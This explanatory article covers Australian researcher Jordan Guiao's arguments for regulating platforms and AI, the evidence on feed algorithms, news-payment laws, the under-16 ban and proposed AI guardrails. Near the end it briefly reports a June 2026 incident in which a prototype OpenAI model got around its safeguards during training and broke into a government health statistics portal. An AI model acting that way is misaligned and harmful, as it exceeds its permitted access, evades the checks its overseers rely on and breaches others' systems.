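# Jordan Guiao's case for regulating tech platforms and AI in Australia

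## Guiao's career and the argument of "Disconnect"

Jordan Guiao is an Australian technology policy researcher and Director of Responsible Technology at Per Capita, a think tank that works mainly on inequality. Guiao wrote *Disconnect* (2022), a book about people who fell into obsession and extremism online. In the book and in various reports, submissions and articles, Guiao argues that Australia let private, foreign-owned companies take over the "public square" without adequate rules. Guiao uses the term for the places where citizens get news, debate and deal with government. Guiao says the country made this mistake with social media and search, and should avoid repeating it with AI by passing binding law early and building some AI of its own for public benefit.

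### From broadcasting to policy

Before moving into policy, Guiao held digital jobs at the commercial broadcaster Network Ten and at Australia's two national public broadcasters, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) and the Special Broadcasting Service (SBS). Guiao was head of social media at SBS. The Australia Institute gives the same title for the ABC job, while Monash University Publishing's *Jordan Guiao* lists that job as digital strategist. Both jobs involved using private platforms to reach audiences for public broadcasting, a dependence Guiao later criticised. In 2018/19, after these jobs, Guiao lived and worked in Silicon Valley.

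Guiao's first policy post was at the Centre for Responsible Technology, part of the Australia Institute, a think tank in Canberra. The centre opened on 20 November 2019 under Peter Lewis, the director of the communications agency Essential Media, according to The Australia Institute's *The People vs Tech* (2019). The centre's stated aim was to correct an "imbalance of power and knowledge" between technology and the people who use it. Guiao was a research fellow there when *Disconnect* came out, and gave the author's proceeds to the institute. By October 2023 Guiao was the centre's director, the title given in SXSW Sydney's *Jordan Guiao*, which advertised a conference session on whether AI would displace human creativity.

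By May 2024 Guiao had moved to Per Capita's Centre of the Public Square, where he is Director of Responsible Technology, according to Per Capita's *Our Team*. Lewis founded that centre too, and the two had already edited a book together, *The Public Square Project*. The older centre has closed, and The Australia Institute's *Centre for Responsible Technology* now carries the label "Defunct".

Both employers are on the left of Australian politics, though their positions differ. The Australia Institute was founded in 1994 and had an income of about A$10.8 million in 2025. Its money comes from philanthropic trusts, individual donors, and grants and commissioned research for businesses, unions and non-government organisations. It says it accepts no donations or commissions from political parties, and it calls itself "fiercely non-partisan". Others commonly call it progressive or left-leaning.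 Critics, some of them in the Labor Party, point out that several of its senior people have worked for the Greens, including co-chief executive Richard Denniss, who was once on the staff of the Greens leader Bob Brown. The institute denies any affiliation and says it will criticise or support any party's policies based on the research.

Per Capita is closer to the unions and to Labor. Per Capita's *Funding* lists its core funders as the law firm Maurice Blackburn, the Australian Council of Trade Unions and two unions, one for public servants and one for communications, electrical and plumbing workers. Per Capita takes no donations from political parties and says that no funder has editorial influence, but Maurice Blackburn's chief executive sits on its board. Its fellows include a serving policy officer of the public servants' union and a national convenor of EMILY's List Australia, a network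 that promotes women in the Labor Party. The union funding is much more relevant to Guiao's writing on AI and jobs, where unions have a stake, than to his writing on conspiracy theories.

Many of Guiao's papers are submissions to government inquiries, and four federal bodies turn up again and again in the debate:

- The eSafety Commissioner regulates online safety, can order the removal of seriously harmful material, and enforces the rule that keeps under-16s from holding accounts on named platforms.
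- The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces competition and consumer law, and has run long inquiries into the market power of the large platforms. Guiao's 2023 submission to one of them had the title "No choice, no rules".
- The Productivity Commission is the government's independent economic research and advisory body.
- The Department of Industry, Science and Resources leads federal policy on AI, and ran the 2023 consultation on "safe and responsible AI" to which Guiao also made a submission.

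### The people in the book

*Disconnect* is mostly about people, whom Guiao sorts into seven types with a chapter each: the online conspiracy theorist, the freedom fighter, the social media narcissist, the hateful troll, the dating app pest, the screen addict and the naive futurist. He talks to "freedom fighters" who opposed Covid restrictions and to followers of QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a secret ring of child abusers controls American politics. The book also covers online gamers, men's rights activists and people absorbed in their own image on social media. Some of these people are far from political extremism, but Guiao thinks a dating app pest and a QAnon believer are both affected by technology that exploits people's weak points until they use it compulsively. He draws on psychology, neuroscience and addiction research to explain how this happens.

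Two of the cases show the path in detail. Diana, whose story Guiao tells partly through a worried friend called Stacey, liked to share conspiracy theories from the internet. Stacey found this odd at first, but then the stories grew more extreme. Guiao presents this as the usual course for QAnon followers, who start by sharing a little with family and close friends, then share more often and share more bizarre material. Kylie lost a job and became homeless during the pandemic, and found solace only in an online group that opposed lockdowns. When members of the movement set off in a convoy to Canberra, Kylie packed the car, took the dog and went. Guiao concludes that people are most open to extremism when they most need a friend or a social service.

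The material that reaches them has often been adapted to local settings. Guiao describes how an American story about sex-trafficking tunnels under Hollywood became one about storm drains under Melbourne. Believers also added Dan Andrews, then premier of Victoria and the face of its strict lockdowns, to the list of politicians they said were held at Guantanamo Bay.

Guiao describes people coming out of obsession as well as falling into it. Stacey kept Diana as a friend, while other families and friends in the book could no longer bear the rants and cut the person off. Guiao therefore advises readers on how to use technology differently and how to treat someone who has been drawn in, and pleads for sympathy because these people are relatives and neighbours. Guiao also wants government regulation modelled on the European Union's privacy law and the AI Act it was then drafting. Guiao asks companies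 to build ethics into the design of their products, and everyone else to stop treating the founders of technology companies as heroes.

In a review for Australian Book Review titled *Online polarisation*, Joshua Krook found the book hard to put down and praised its humility and empathy. Krook thought its real contribution was to show how people were harmed in a story that everybody already knew in outline from the news. Krook also thought Guiao was too easy on Australia, and wanted to read about the Australian think tanks that take money from Microsoft and Google, the country's lack of a comprehensive privacy law, and how Tinder and Facebook test new features there before releasing them elsewhere.

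That criticism is fair about the think tanks, which are an odd omission in a book by someone who worked at one. Krook overstates the point about privacy. Australia has had a Privacy Act since 1988, and it covers large companies, although in 2022 it exempted most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less. The description of Australia as a laggard is also out of date. A briefing from the Parliament of Australia now says the country has led the world in several areas of platform regulation, including age checks for social media, but expresses doubt about how far such rules can reach.

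Krook never questions that social media is to blame, though. The review begins by comparing the book to a murder mystery in which the reader learns on page one that social media is the killer.

### What experiments on feeds have found

Guiao's interviews cannot establish that. Guiao sought out people who had already become obsessed and found that they had used social media along the way, but so had nearly everyone else. Estimating how common the path is would require knowing how many people used the same platforms just as heavily and came to no harm. We would also need some idea of what Kylie would have done without the online group to say what caused it. Kylie had also lost a job and a home during a pandemic, and any of these might have been enough to make a protest movement attractive.

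Academic work on QAnon had not filled the gap either. *Down the Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Hole* (2023), a book chapter on how people become followers, reported that a systematic study was still lacking. The chapter treats online misinformation as part of the background to QAnon's rise, along with polarised politics, populism and mistrust of authoritative sources.

Randomised experiments avoid part of the problem because chance decides who receives which feed. The largest took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns both, let outside academics design the studies with its own researchers, on users who had agreed to take part. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* For three months, a randomly chosen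 part of each group saw the newest posts first instead of posts ranked by Meta's algorithm.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources, the opposite of what we would expect if the algorithms were promoting it. On Facebook, however, they saw less abusive language. The researchers found no significant difference in how far apart people stood on the issues, or in affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party and its supporters.

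The fall in time spent supports the first step of Guiao's path, from design to heavy use. Heavy use need not be compulsive, but there is separate evidence that some of it is. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid some of about 2,000 American smartphone users to cut back, and let some set limits on their own future use. Those paid to cut back still used social media less after the payments stopped, a sign of habit, and many people chose to set limits. Fitting an economic model to the results, the economists attributed 31% of these ordinary users' social media use to self-control problems.

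The 2020 studies gave much less support to the later steps of the argument, from the feed to belief. Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, tested the "filter bubble", the idea that people harden their views because they hear only from their own side. About half of what the median user saw came from like-minded sources. In an experiment with 23,377 users, the team cut that exposure by about a third for a random group over three months. They found no change on any of eight measures chosen in advance, which included ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than about an eighth of a standard deviation. Another experiment in the series removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. People then saw far less political news and knew less of the news as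 a result, but their opinions did not change.

These results do not rule out harm from the platform. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in a reply published in *Science*, showed that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place during the study period, so the "normal" algorithm used for comparison let through less misinformation than usual. The participants were adults who had used Facebook for years, and three months may be too short to undo any effects of that use. Everyone else's feed stayed the same, so the experiments could not show how politics might differ if the platform changed for all its users at once. An average over 23,000 people can also hide severe harm to twenty of them, and Guiao's book is about cases like these.

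Newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have found effects where the Facebook studies found none. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that let them re-sort people's feeds without the company's help. They tested it on 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up the feed for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of them came to feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The change is small, but the researchers estimated that it roughly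 matched the shift in American opinion over three years.

This experiment shows the effect a feed can have if someone makes it more hostile, but not whether the platform's own ranking does so. The best evidence on that question is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared what Twitter's algorithm showed about 800 users in early 2023 with what they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm favoured angry posts and posts that attacked the other side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. This is strong, direct support for Guiao's claim that the harm comes from design, and not simply from what people want to read.

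Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, tested the platform's real algorithm. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in some of their views, such as which policies mattered most and how they saw the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the other way did not become less conservative. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This may explain why the earlier Facebook and Instagram experiment found no such effect, since it only switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years.

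Even so, seven weeks of X's algorithm did not change participants' affective polarisation or party loyalty, although their views on some current issues shifted. These changes are not close to what happened to Diana, and no experiment could ethically try to do the same to someone else.

The closest thing to a test of the whole path is an observational study by Chen, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2023). *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and matched it with their survey answers. A small group did most of the viewing of extremist channels. Its members had already scored high on resentment of women and of racial minorities, and they tended to arrive through subscriptions or links from other sites. YouTube's recommendations seldom led anyone else there. YouTube had changed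 its system in 2019 to recommend such videos less, so more people may have followed the path Guiao describes before then. But if the 2020 pattern is typical, a rule about recommendations would do little for people who have already subscribed, and the friend or social service that Kylie lacked would matter more.

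## Regulating platforms: news payments, online safety and the under-16 ban

Much of Guiao's policy work rests on the complaint that the public square now belongs to companies that answer to advertisers and shareholders. That complaint would stand even if every Facebook feed were harmless.

### A public alternative to Facebook

Guiao and Lewis (2021) made this case in *The Public Square Project*, an April 2021 research report that preceded their book of the same name. Two months earlier, Facebook had blocked news in Australia in protest at a bill that would make it pay publishers. The block also hit unrelated pages, including those of the Bureau of Meteorology and Fire and Rescue NSW. Guiao and Lewis called the block "a commercially motivated attack on Australian democracy".

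They thought Facebook was unfit to host civic life partly because it ranks posts to keep people engaged, which in their view favours emotion over civility and fiction over fact. The evidence on feeds is too mixed to support that claim by itself. They also objected that Facebook could shut Australians out whenever this suited its business, a claim that was better supported because Facebook had just done it.

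Their alternative was a public social network built out from the ABC. They took the model from John Reith, the BBC's first director general, who wanted radio to serve neither the state nor advertisers. Each user would have one verified profile for commenting on and sharing ABC material. Users could also post their own work, as regional photographers and artists once did on the ABC Open service. Governments would consult people there through surveys, online town halls and citizens' juries. The software that ranked posts would be open to inspection, and its managers would judge it by the quality of information and users' wellbeing rather than traffic. Other accredited news publishers might join later, and the network could then separate from the ABC.

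The Australia Institute poll that Guiao and Lewis cite is weak evidence of demand. In the poll, 61% of people agreed that they would like to see better alternatives to platforms like Facebook, but that is easy to agree with, and the question mentioned neither a public network nor its cost. The poll also found that 57% agreed that the largest platforms "have too much power and should be broken up", which combines two opinions in one question. Guiao and Lewis also infer that the ABC could move most Australians to new online functions, because the ABC News app topped the download charts for several days during Facebook's block. But downloading an app to read the news doesn't show that people would use it to talk to their friends.

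The report acknowledges other difficulties. The ABC had switched off comments on its own sites, partly because moderating them took so much labour, and sent its audience to Facebook to talk. An appendix lists several rivals to Facebook that closed or stayed small. The report doesn't estimate the cost, but it suggests meeting it with a tax on digital advertising and savings on government consultations. According to ACS's *The ABC should become a social media platform*, Lewis acknowledged the objection about cost at the launch and replied that the ABC was the place to start because nobody could build such a network from scratch.

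A network that isn't designed to maximise engagement may also hold less of people's attention, as chronological feeds did in the 2020 experiments. Another problem is political, because a publicly funded body would decide which citizens' posts to remove. The ABC's legal independence helps, but it is already regularly accused of bias in its journalism and would face similar accusations over how it moderates users' comments.

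Government consultation is the part of the plan with the best precedent. Taiwan's official platform, Join, had more than four million participants by the report's count, and it was useful without replacing Facebook. A later discussion paper by Lewis et al. (November 2025), written without Guiao, also concentrates on civic platforms through which governments can listen and respond to the public.

### Who pays for news

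Building an alternative would take years, during which Australians would still depend on the existing companies. In *No choice, no rules*, a submission for the ACCC's March 2023 report on social media, Guiao called Facebook and YouTube "must haves" with no viable substitute. Guiao asked for investigations into possible antitrust breaches and for investment in local platforms. The ACCC shared much of this view. Its chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said people feel compelled to use a service because their family, friends or colleagues are on it, and so accept data collection they do not want, iTnews reported in *Despite the popularity of TikTok, Meta still has the market power*.

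News publishers have a similar problem, since they need the platforms' audiences more than the platforms need any one publisher. The News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 was Parliament's attempt to even this up. On paper it works as follows:

1. The Treasurer "designates" a platform, which brings it under the Code. The Treasurer must first consider whether the platform has a significant bargaining advantage over Australian news businesses, and whether it already supports them through voluntary deals.
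2. News businesses register with the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which checks their revenue, their professional standards and whether they mainly produce news.
3. The designated platform must bargain in good faith with registered businesses, and must warn them of changes to its algorithms that would significantly affect their traffic.
4. If three months of bargaining and then mediation fail, the dispute over payment can go to arbitration. Each side submits one final offer and the arbitrators normally have to choose between them.

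The last rule discourages extreme bids, because if a publisher asks for an absurd sum or a platform offers almost nothing, the arbitrators will likely pick the other side's figure.

Facebook restored news after the government amended the bill so that voluntary deals would weigh against designating a platform. Google and Facebook's owner, Meta, then signed more than 30 deals, and the Treasurer designated neither company. But Facebook turned down some well-known outlets, including SBS and The Conversation. Lewis responded on behalf of the Centre for Responsible Technology, calling on the government to bring Facebook under the Code.

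Guiao's employer, Per Capita, took a similar view three years later. Its *Submission to the Inquiry on the Influence and Impacts of Social Media*, sent to a parliamentary committee in July 2024, names no individual author but comes from Guiao's centre. Per Capita credited the Code with benefits, such as money that the ABC said it had used to hire regional journalists, but thought it stood on "shaky foundations" because, without designation, platforms could withdraw whenever they wanted. It recommended building on the Code, setting up a digital ministry in Cabinet and funding public alternatives to the platforms.

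Critics also objected that the Code was a political bargain that let the largest publishers use the state to extract money from a richer industry. Kevin Rudd, a former Labor prime minister who campaigns against News Corp, argued that the Code's design favoured that company, according to the encyclopedia entry *News Media Bargaining Code*. The Financial Times said the Code tipped the scales towards "big media empires", as quoted in CCIA's *WTAS Resource on News Media Bargaining Code* (2024). CCIA is a lobby group for technology companies and chose quotations that suit its case, but neither Rudd nor the Financial Times is a natural ally of Facebook. On the blog Snurb (2024), the media scholar Axel Bruns called the Code "thoroughly misshapen" because it made one industry cross-subsidise another.

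The deals are secret, so this criticism is hard to test, but the incentives support it. A platform that wanted to avoid designation had most reason to satisfy the companies with the most political influence, and much less to pay a small regional paper. Reset Australia (2023), a group that works on digital harms, proposed that regulators, rather than the minister, decide designation using set criteria. This would have addressed the political influence, but a platform could still have avoided paying by dropping news.

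In February 2024, Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian news deals, which were worth an estimated A$70 million a year, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Self deprecating and inconsistent* (2024). The government could have designated Meta under the News Media Bargaining Code, but Meta had already responded to a similar law in Canada by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there.

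The government responded with the News Bargaining Incentive, which it announced in December 2024 and Parliament passed on 20 August 2026. The law charges large social media and search companies a percentage of their Australian advertising revenue and reduces the charge if they pay for news. It applies to groups with more than A$250 million of that revenue, which are Meta, Google, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn. They owe the charge even if they carry no news (Stan 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*), so Meta can no longer avoid paying by removing news. The law began on 27 August 2026 and applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the ATO's *News bargaining incentive*.

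SBS News' *Australia's new media bargaining laws put pressure on tech platforms to pay* (2026) gives the rate as 2.5%, while the accounting firm KPMG (2026) and the law firm JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* give 2.75%. The higher figure is more likely to be right, since both firms were explaining the legislation in detail.

A platform with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue would then owe A$27.5 million. Each dollar it pays to a large publisher counts as A$1.50 against the charge, and each dollar to a small or medium-sized one counts as A$2. It could clear the whole charge by paying large publishers about A$18.3 million, or smaller ones A$13.75 million. It must make deals with at least eight news businesses, and no single deal can cover more than a quarter of the charge. If it makes no deals, the government collects the money and passes it to the news industry.

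This fixes the weakness Per Capita identified, since a platform can no longer avoid paying by walking away. It does less to limit how much of the money goes to large publishers. In early August the government cut the limit on a single outlet's share from 25% to 17%, then restored the 25% limit within about a week after Nine and News Corp objected, as AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reported. At 25%, four big deals can offset the whole charge, and the other four could be much smaller. At 17%, it would have taken at least six big deals. The double credit for small publishers encourages platforms to make deals with them, but it will take a few years of deals to see whether this outweighs the effect of the higher limit.

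CCIA objects that the law is simply a tax, and calls it one in the title of its briefing, *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026). That description is reasonable, because a company owes the charge on its revenue even if it never shows any news. Such a charge also undercuts the original argument for the Code, that platforms should pay for the news they use.

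The law is also in tension with a comment by Guiao in Booktopia's *Read a Q&A with Peter Lewis and Jordan Guiao* (2021). Asked what a sustainable media model would look like, Guiao first said that the media should not rely too heavily on Google and Facebook. Guiao was referring to the platforms' control over access to audiences, but a newsroom also relies on Google if it pays its reporters with Google's money.

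News payments are a small part of what Per Capita wants. Its August 2024 *Submission to the ACCC Digital Platform Services Inquiry*, which again names no author, did not mention the Code and recommended that Australia at least match two European Union laws. The Digital Markets Act stops the largest platforms from favouring their own services and makes some of them work with competitors' products. The Digital Services Act covers illegal content, advertising and transparency. The submission's main example was the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, who had to sue Meta in California over scam advertisements that used his name and image, because Meta had ignored his representatives elsewhere. An ordinary victim had little hope of getting an answer in Australia if Forrest could not.

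In its submission, Per Capita argued that the companies could easily follow European rules in Australia because they already comply with them in Europe. This is partly true, but the companies have sometimes responded to European law by withholding products. Meta launched Threads in the EU five months later than in the United States, and companies would lose less by withholding products from Australia, a much smaller market. Per Capita also gave the maximum fine under both the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act as 10% of turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. Those limits apply only to the Digital Markets Act, while the limit under the Digital Services Act is 6%.

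### Removing posts or changing the system

Two months earlier, Per Capita had made a more detailed case for part of the European approach in a submission to the government's review of the Online Safety Act. That submission also lists only the institute as author. Per Capita (2024) argued that Australia has strong laws about online content but weak ones about the "risk-producing systems" that spread it.

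A case from that April illustrates the difference. After a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney, the eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove 65 posts containing the footage. X hid them from users in Australia but left them up elsewhere. The Federal Court declined to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide them worldwide, and eSafety dropped the case. The dispute concerned particular posts that people had already seen. A law about systems would apply before any attack. Regulators would examine whether X's recommendations and autoplay push violent footage at people who never looked for it, and whether the company had assessed that risk and acted on it.

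Per Capita wanted a single, broad duty of care to do this. Platforms would have to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that their services do not appreciably harm users or anyone else. The rest of the submission is mostly about making the duty enforceable:

- A regulator could investigate complaints and prosecute breaches, with penalties that depend on severity, and the industry would pay for its work.
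- Very large platforms would assess their risks every year, submit to independent audits and publish regular reports on moderation, as they do in the EU.
- Approved researchers would get access to platform data.
- The requirements would grow with a platform's size and number of Australian users, and would have to respect freedom of expression.

The idea came from two British academics, Lorna Woods and William Perrin. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 turned their single duty into several, many of them tied to types of content, and Per Capita thought this drew attention back to individual posts. Lewis had asked for a "systemic response" to online harms well before this, in evidence to a parliamentary committee (Lewis 2022).

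The approach fits the finding that Twitter's algorithm favoured divisive political posts that its users did not prefer. The submission's own evidence of harm is weaker. It cites an eSafety survey in which 75% of adults reported a negative experience online within a year, up from 58% in 2019, and another in which many young people blamed social media for worsening mental health. These surveys show that people are unhappy with what happens online, but not how much of this is due to platform design rather than users' behaviour.

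A broad duty could also lead companies to delete too much. Per Capita warned that fines for harmful content have this effect under the existing law, because companies lose little by deleting a lawful post, but it did not notice that fines for failing to prevent harm could do the same. Much would depend on what counts as harm, and the submission is inconsistent on this. In one place users must not be "appreciably harmed", and in another they must be "free from harm". The first wording is much better, because no service with millions of users could keep them all free from harm.

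The government accepted the main idea. It announced in November 2024 that it would legislate a digital duty of care, and a year later it was still consulting on the details.

Guiao has also asked for rules on influencers. In a report for the Centre for Responsible Technology, Guiao said they were "profiting while spreading misinformation and shoddy advice online". *No choice, no rules* recommended holding influencers to the same advertising standards as the mainstream media, and banning those without qualifications from giving medical or financial advice.

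### The under-16 ban

Parliament passed a much blunter rule while the duty of care was still under discussion. Since 10 December 2025, named platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The initial list had ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. A company that fails to take these steps can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but the law does not punish children or their parents.

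Guiao does not appear to have taken a public position on the under-16 ban. Per Capita's July 2024 submission went to a parliamentary committee that was examining age verification among other subjects, but it addressed news, misinformation and algorithms instead. None of the publications listed on Per Capita's *Responsible Technology* page, which runs to September 2025, is about the ban. Guiao's other views do not show where he stands, because someone who wants safer platforms might welcome the ban as a start or might think it lets the companies avoid responsibility.

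Governments have defended such bans as protection from cyberbullying, sexual exploitation and scams (Ang 2025, *Australia will start banning kids from social media this week*). A stronger argument is that families cannot solve the problem one at a time. A 13-year-old who leaves Instagram alone loses touch with friends who stay, so parents give in even if most would prefer that no children were there. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2023 working paper by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, found something similar among American university students. The average TikTok user wanted to be paid to give it up alone, but would have paid to have everyone at the university give it up together. A law can make everyone leave at once, which no parent can do. The students were adults, though, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how serious it is for children.

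The first objection to the under-16 ban is that it does little to change the platforms. It leaves recommendations and endless feeds as they were for everyone aged 16 and over, so children get them in full when they turn 16. Brookings' *How will bans on social media affect children* suggests that rules on design could work better and would also help adults. Apps and Beckman, in *Response to the Joint Select Committee on Social Media and Australian Society*, object that age limits do not teach children to use social media safely. Almeida-Amir and Vromen (2026), in *Why an under 16s social media ban won't improve online safety*, argue that governments should support young people's participation online and involve them in making the policy. A ban may also harm some isolated teenagers, such as a gay teenager in a country town, more than it helps the average child.

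A duty of care would answer the objection about design, and a country can have both a duty of care and a ban. It is harder to tell whether the ban keeps children off the platforms. In January 2026 the government said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s. This was more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many must have been second accounts or ones that nobody used. The figure shows that the companies acted on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how many children opened new accounts with a false age or borrowed an older sibling's. The law also doesn't stop children from watching YouTube without logging in, and parental controls tied to an account don't work when they do. To learn whether children are better off, researchers will have to follow their sleep, friendships and mental health for several years.

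Britain announced its own ban on children using social media in June 2026, to protect young people from harmful content and excessive screen time, according to Associated Press' *Britain is banning children from using social media* (2026).

The Digital Freedom Project, a campaign group led by a New South Wales politician, and two 15-year-olds challenged the ban in Australia's High Court in November 2025. Reddit filed its own case the following month. Both cases rely on the freedom of political communication that the court has found to be implied in the constitution. The challengers argue that people who will soon vote have an interest in political debate now, and that much of it happens on the platforms they have just had to leave.

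## An Australian AI Act and an AI Commissioner

Australia set an age limit for social media more than a decade after children started using it. Guiao wants the country to act much earlier on AI. In 2023 he proposed a handful of specific rules, and by late 2024 he was calling for a dedicated AI Act with its own regulator.

### Five requests in 2023

The government opened its consultation on "safe and responsible AI" in June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *No ‘Responsible AI’ without transparency and accountability*, Guiao (2023) asked for five things.

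Guiao wanted companies to disclose what data they train their models on and where they got it. He wrote that the enormous collections of text and images used for training often included books used without their authors' consent, posts that their writers had no idea could be used this way, and data that people assumed was private, such as health and financial records. Without disclosure, neither the public nor a regulator can check what the collections contain.

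Guiao also wanted the Privacy Act to cover AI explicitly. Companies would have to collect only the data they need, use it only for the purpose people gave it for, and get proper consent. His example was Gmail, since few people who open an account expect Google to train AI on their emails.

Guiao also called for payment to the writers, musicians, journalists, programmers and others whose work is used to train AI. A few publishers had begun to negotiate licences with AI companies, but he wanted a rule that bound every owner of a large AI system. The News Media Bargaining Code had already shown that voluntary deals can be fragile. A Senate committee later recommended that developers disclose their use of copyrighted works and pay for it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Final report*.

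Guiao also distrusted AI research and training funded by technology companies. He gave the example of the National AI Centre, then part of the national science agency, CSIRO, which he described as part of a A$1 billion Google program. He wanted independent oversight of the centre's work, pointing out that Google had fired Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team whose research criticised large models. (Google said Gebru had resigned.) His description overstated the centre's dependence on Google, because the federal government had announced it with public money in the May 2021 budget, months before Google's program. Still, a body that teaches businesses to use AI responsibly should be able to disclose what its corporate partners pay for.

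Finally, Guiao asked the government to draw up a register of AI risks and place a moratorium on the most harmful uses. He suggested that the moratorium cover political manipulation with deepfakes, social scoring systems that target particular groups, and automated weapons and military systems. The last category is far too broad. For decades, navies have used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and few people would want Australia to stop using them.

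### Who answers for a faulty hiring tool

Technology companies and the government both liked the phrase "Responsible AI", which Guiao criticised in Per Capita's *A Public, Australian AI*, published in May 2024. He objected partly that the phrase treats AI as an agent that could be responsible for something. This objection is weak, because companies normally use the phrase to describe how their staff build and test products. His better point was that the phrase doesn't identify who must answer for harm. He listed the engineers who develop a system, their executives, the firms that license it, those that deploy it and the people who use it, and wanted the law to specify which of them would face consequences.

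Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applications, and the tool has learned from old hiring records to mark down people with career gaps. A supermarket chain buys it, and a store manager interviews only the top ten applicants. A woman who took three years off to raise children never gets a call. Even if all three parties have signed up to principles on Responsible AI, the software company can say it told customers to check the rankings, the chain can say it had no way to look inside the product, and the manager can say head office required the tool.

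Under Australian discrimination law, the woman can complain about the chain even if nobody there meant to disadvantage women. But she would first have to find out that a tool had ranked her, and then show what it did. Even if she won, that wouldn't make the software company fix the tool for its other customers.

The government proposed a way to close this gap in September 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) set out ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The software company would have to test the tool, keep records and tell buyers about its limits. The chain would have to monitor the results, ensure a person could overrule them, tell applicants that it was using AI and give them a way to challenge the outcome. The proposal answers Guiao's objection more fully than he did, since he never said how to divide responsibility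 along the supply chain.

Guiao also accused technology companies of "ethics washing", or promoting vague principles to prevent binding laws. He cited Google, whose chief executive called for AI regulation while the company asked Australia to relax its copyright rules. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a company can honestly want one law and oppose another, but it is a good reason not to let companies choose which rules apply to them.

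### Lists of uses

The department offered three ways to legislate the guardrails: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law for existing regulators to apply, or pass an AI Act for the whole economy. Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) backed an AI Act, with an AI Commissioner to enforce it. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) also favoured an AI Act, and the consumer group CHOICE wanted both an Act and a Commissioner who could make rules and seek criminal penalties.

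Per Capita also asked for published lists of high-risk, medium-risk and low-risk uses, so that nobody would be unsure which rules applied. Lists work well for the hiring tool, because the supermarket chain would find "ranking job applicants" on the high-risk list and know which rules to follow.

Lists of high-risk and low-risk uses work badly for general-purpose models, because the developer can't know in advance how customers will use them. The models behind ChatGPT, for example, can rank applicants, write software and answer medical questions. The low-risk list could even do harm, because a business might still rely on it after its customer service chatbot had started advising people about medication. The department had recognised the problem and proposed treating advanced general-purpose models as a separate category, although the Reserve Bank of Australia asked for a clearer definition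 in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*.

An incident in June 2026 exposed a bigger gap. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that a prototype OpenAI model got around its safeguards during training and broke into an Australian government health statistics portal. No customer had used the model, so a list of uses could not have covered it.

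CHOICE wanted the law to set principles for deciding what is high-risk. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) wanted a definition that the government could update, and another for high-risk general-purpose models. The European Union combines these approaches. It has a list of high-risk uses, which it can amend, and separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models. Per Capita's plan could work the same way if the AI Commissioner kept the lists current, but developers' duties would have to depend on what a model can do.

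Per Capita also asked how the new rules would apply to products already on sale. This matters more for AI than for most products, because companies keep updating their models. If the law exempted existing products, a company could avoid the new rules by adding major new abilities to an old product as an update.

### Robodebt and simple algorithms

Per Capita next made proposals about automated decisions by government. Its *Submission to the Consultation Paper on the Use of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which names no individual author, started from Robodebt, a federal scheme that automatically demanded money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The submission recommended stricter treatment of AI than of simple algorithms. It also proposed that agencies publish the name and version of the software behind each automated system, and the name of its developer, so that people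 could trace who was accountable. Per Capita also wanted penalties, noting that none of the 12 public servants whom an inquiry found in breach of their code of conduct over Robodebt had lost their jobs.

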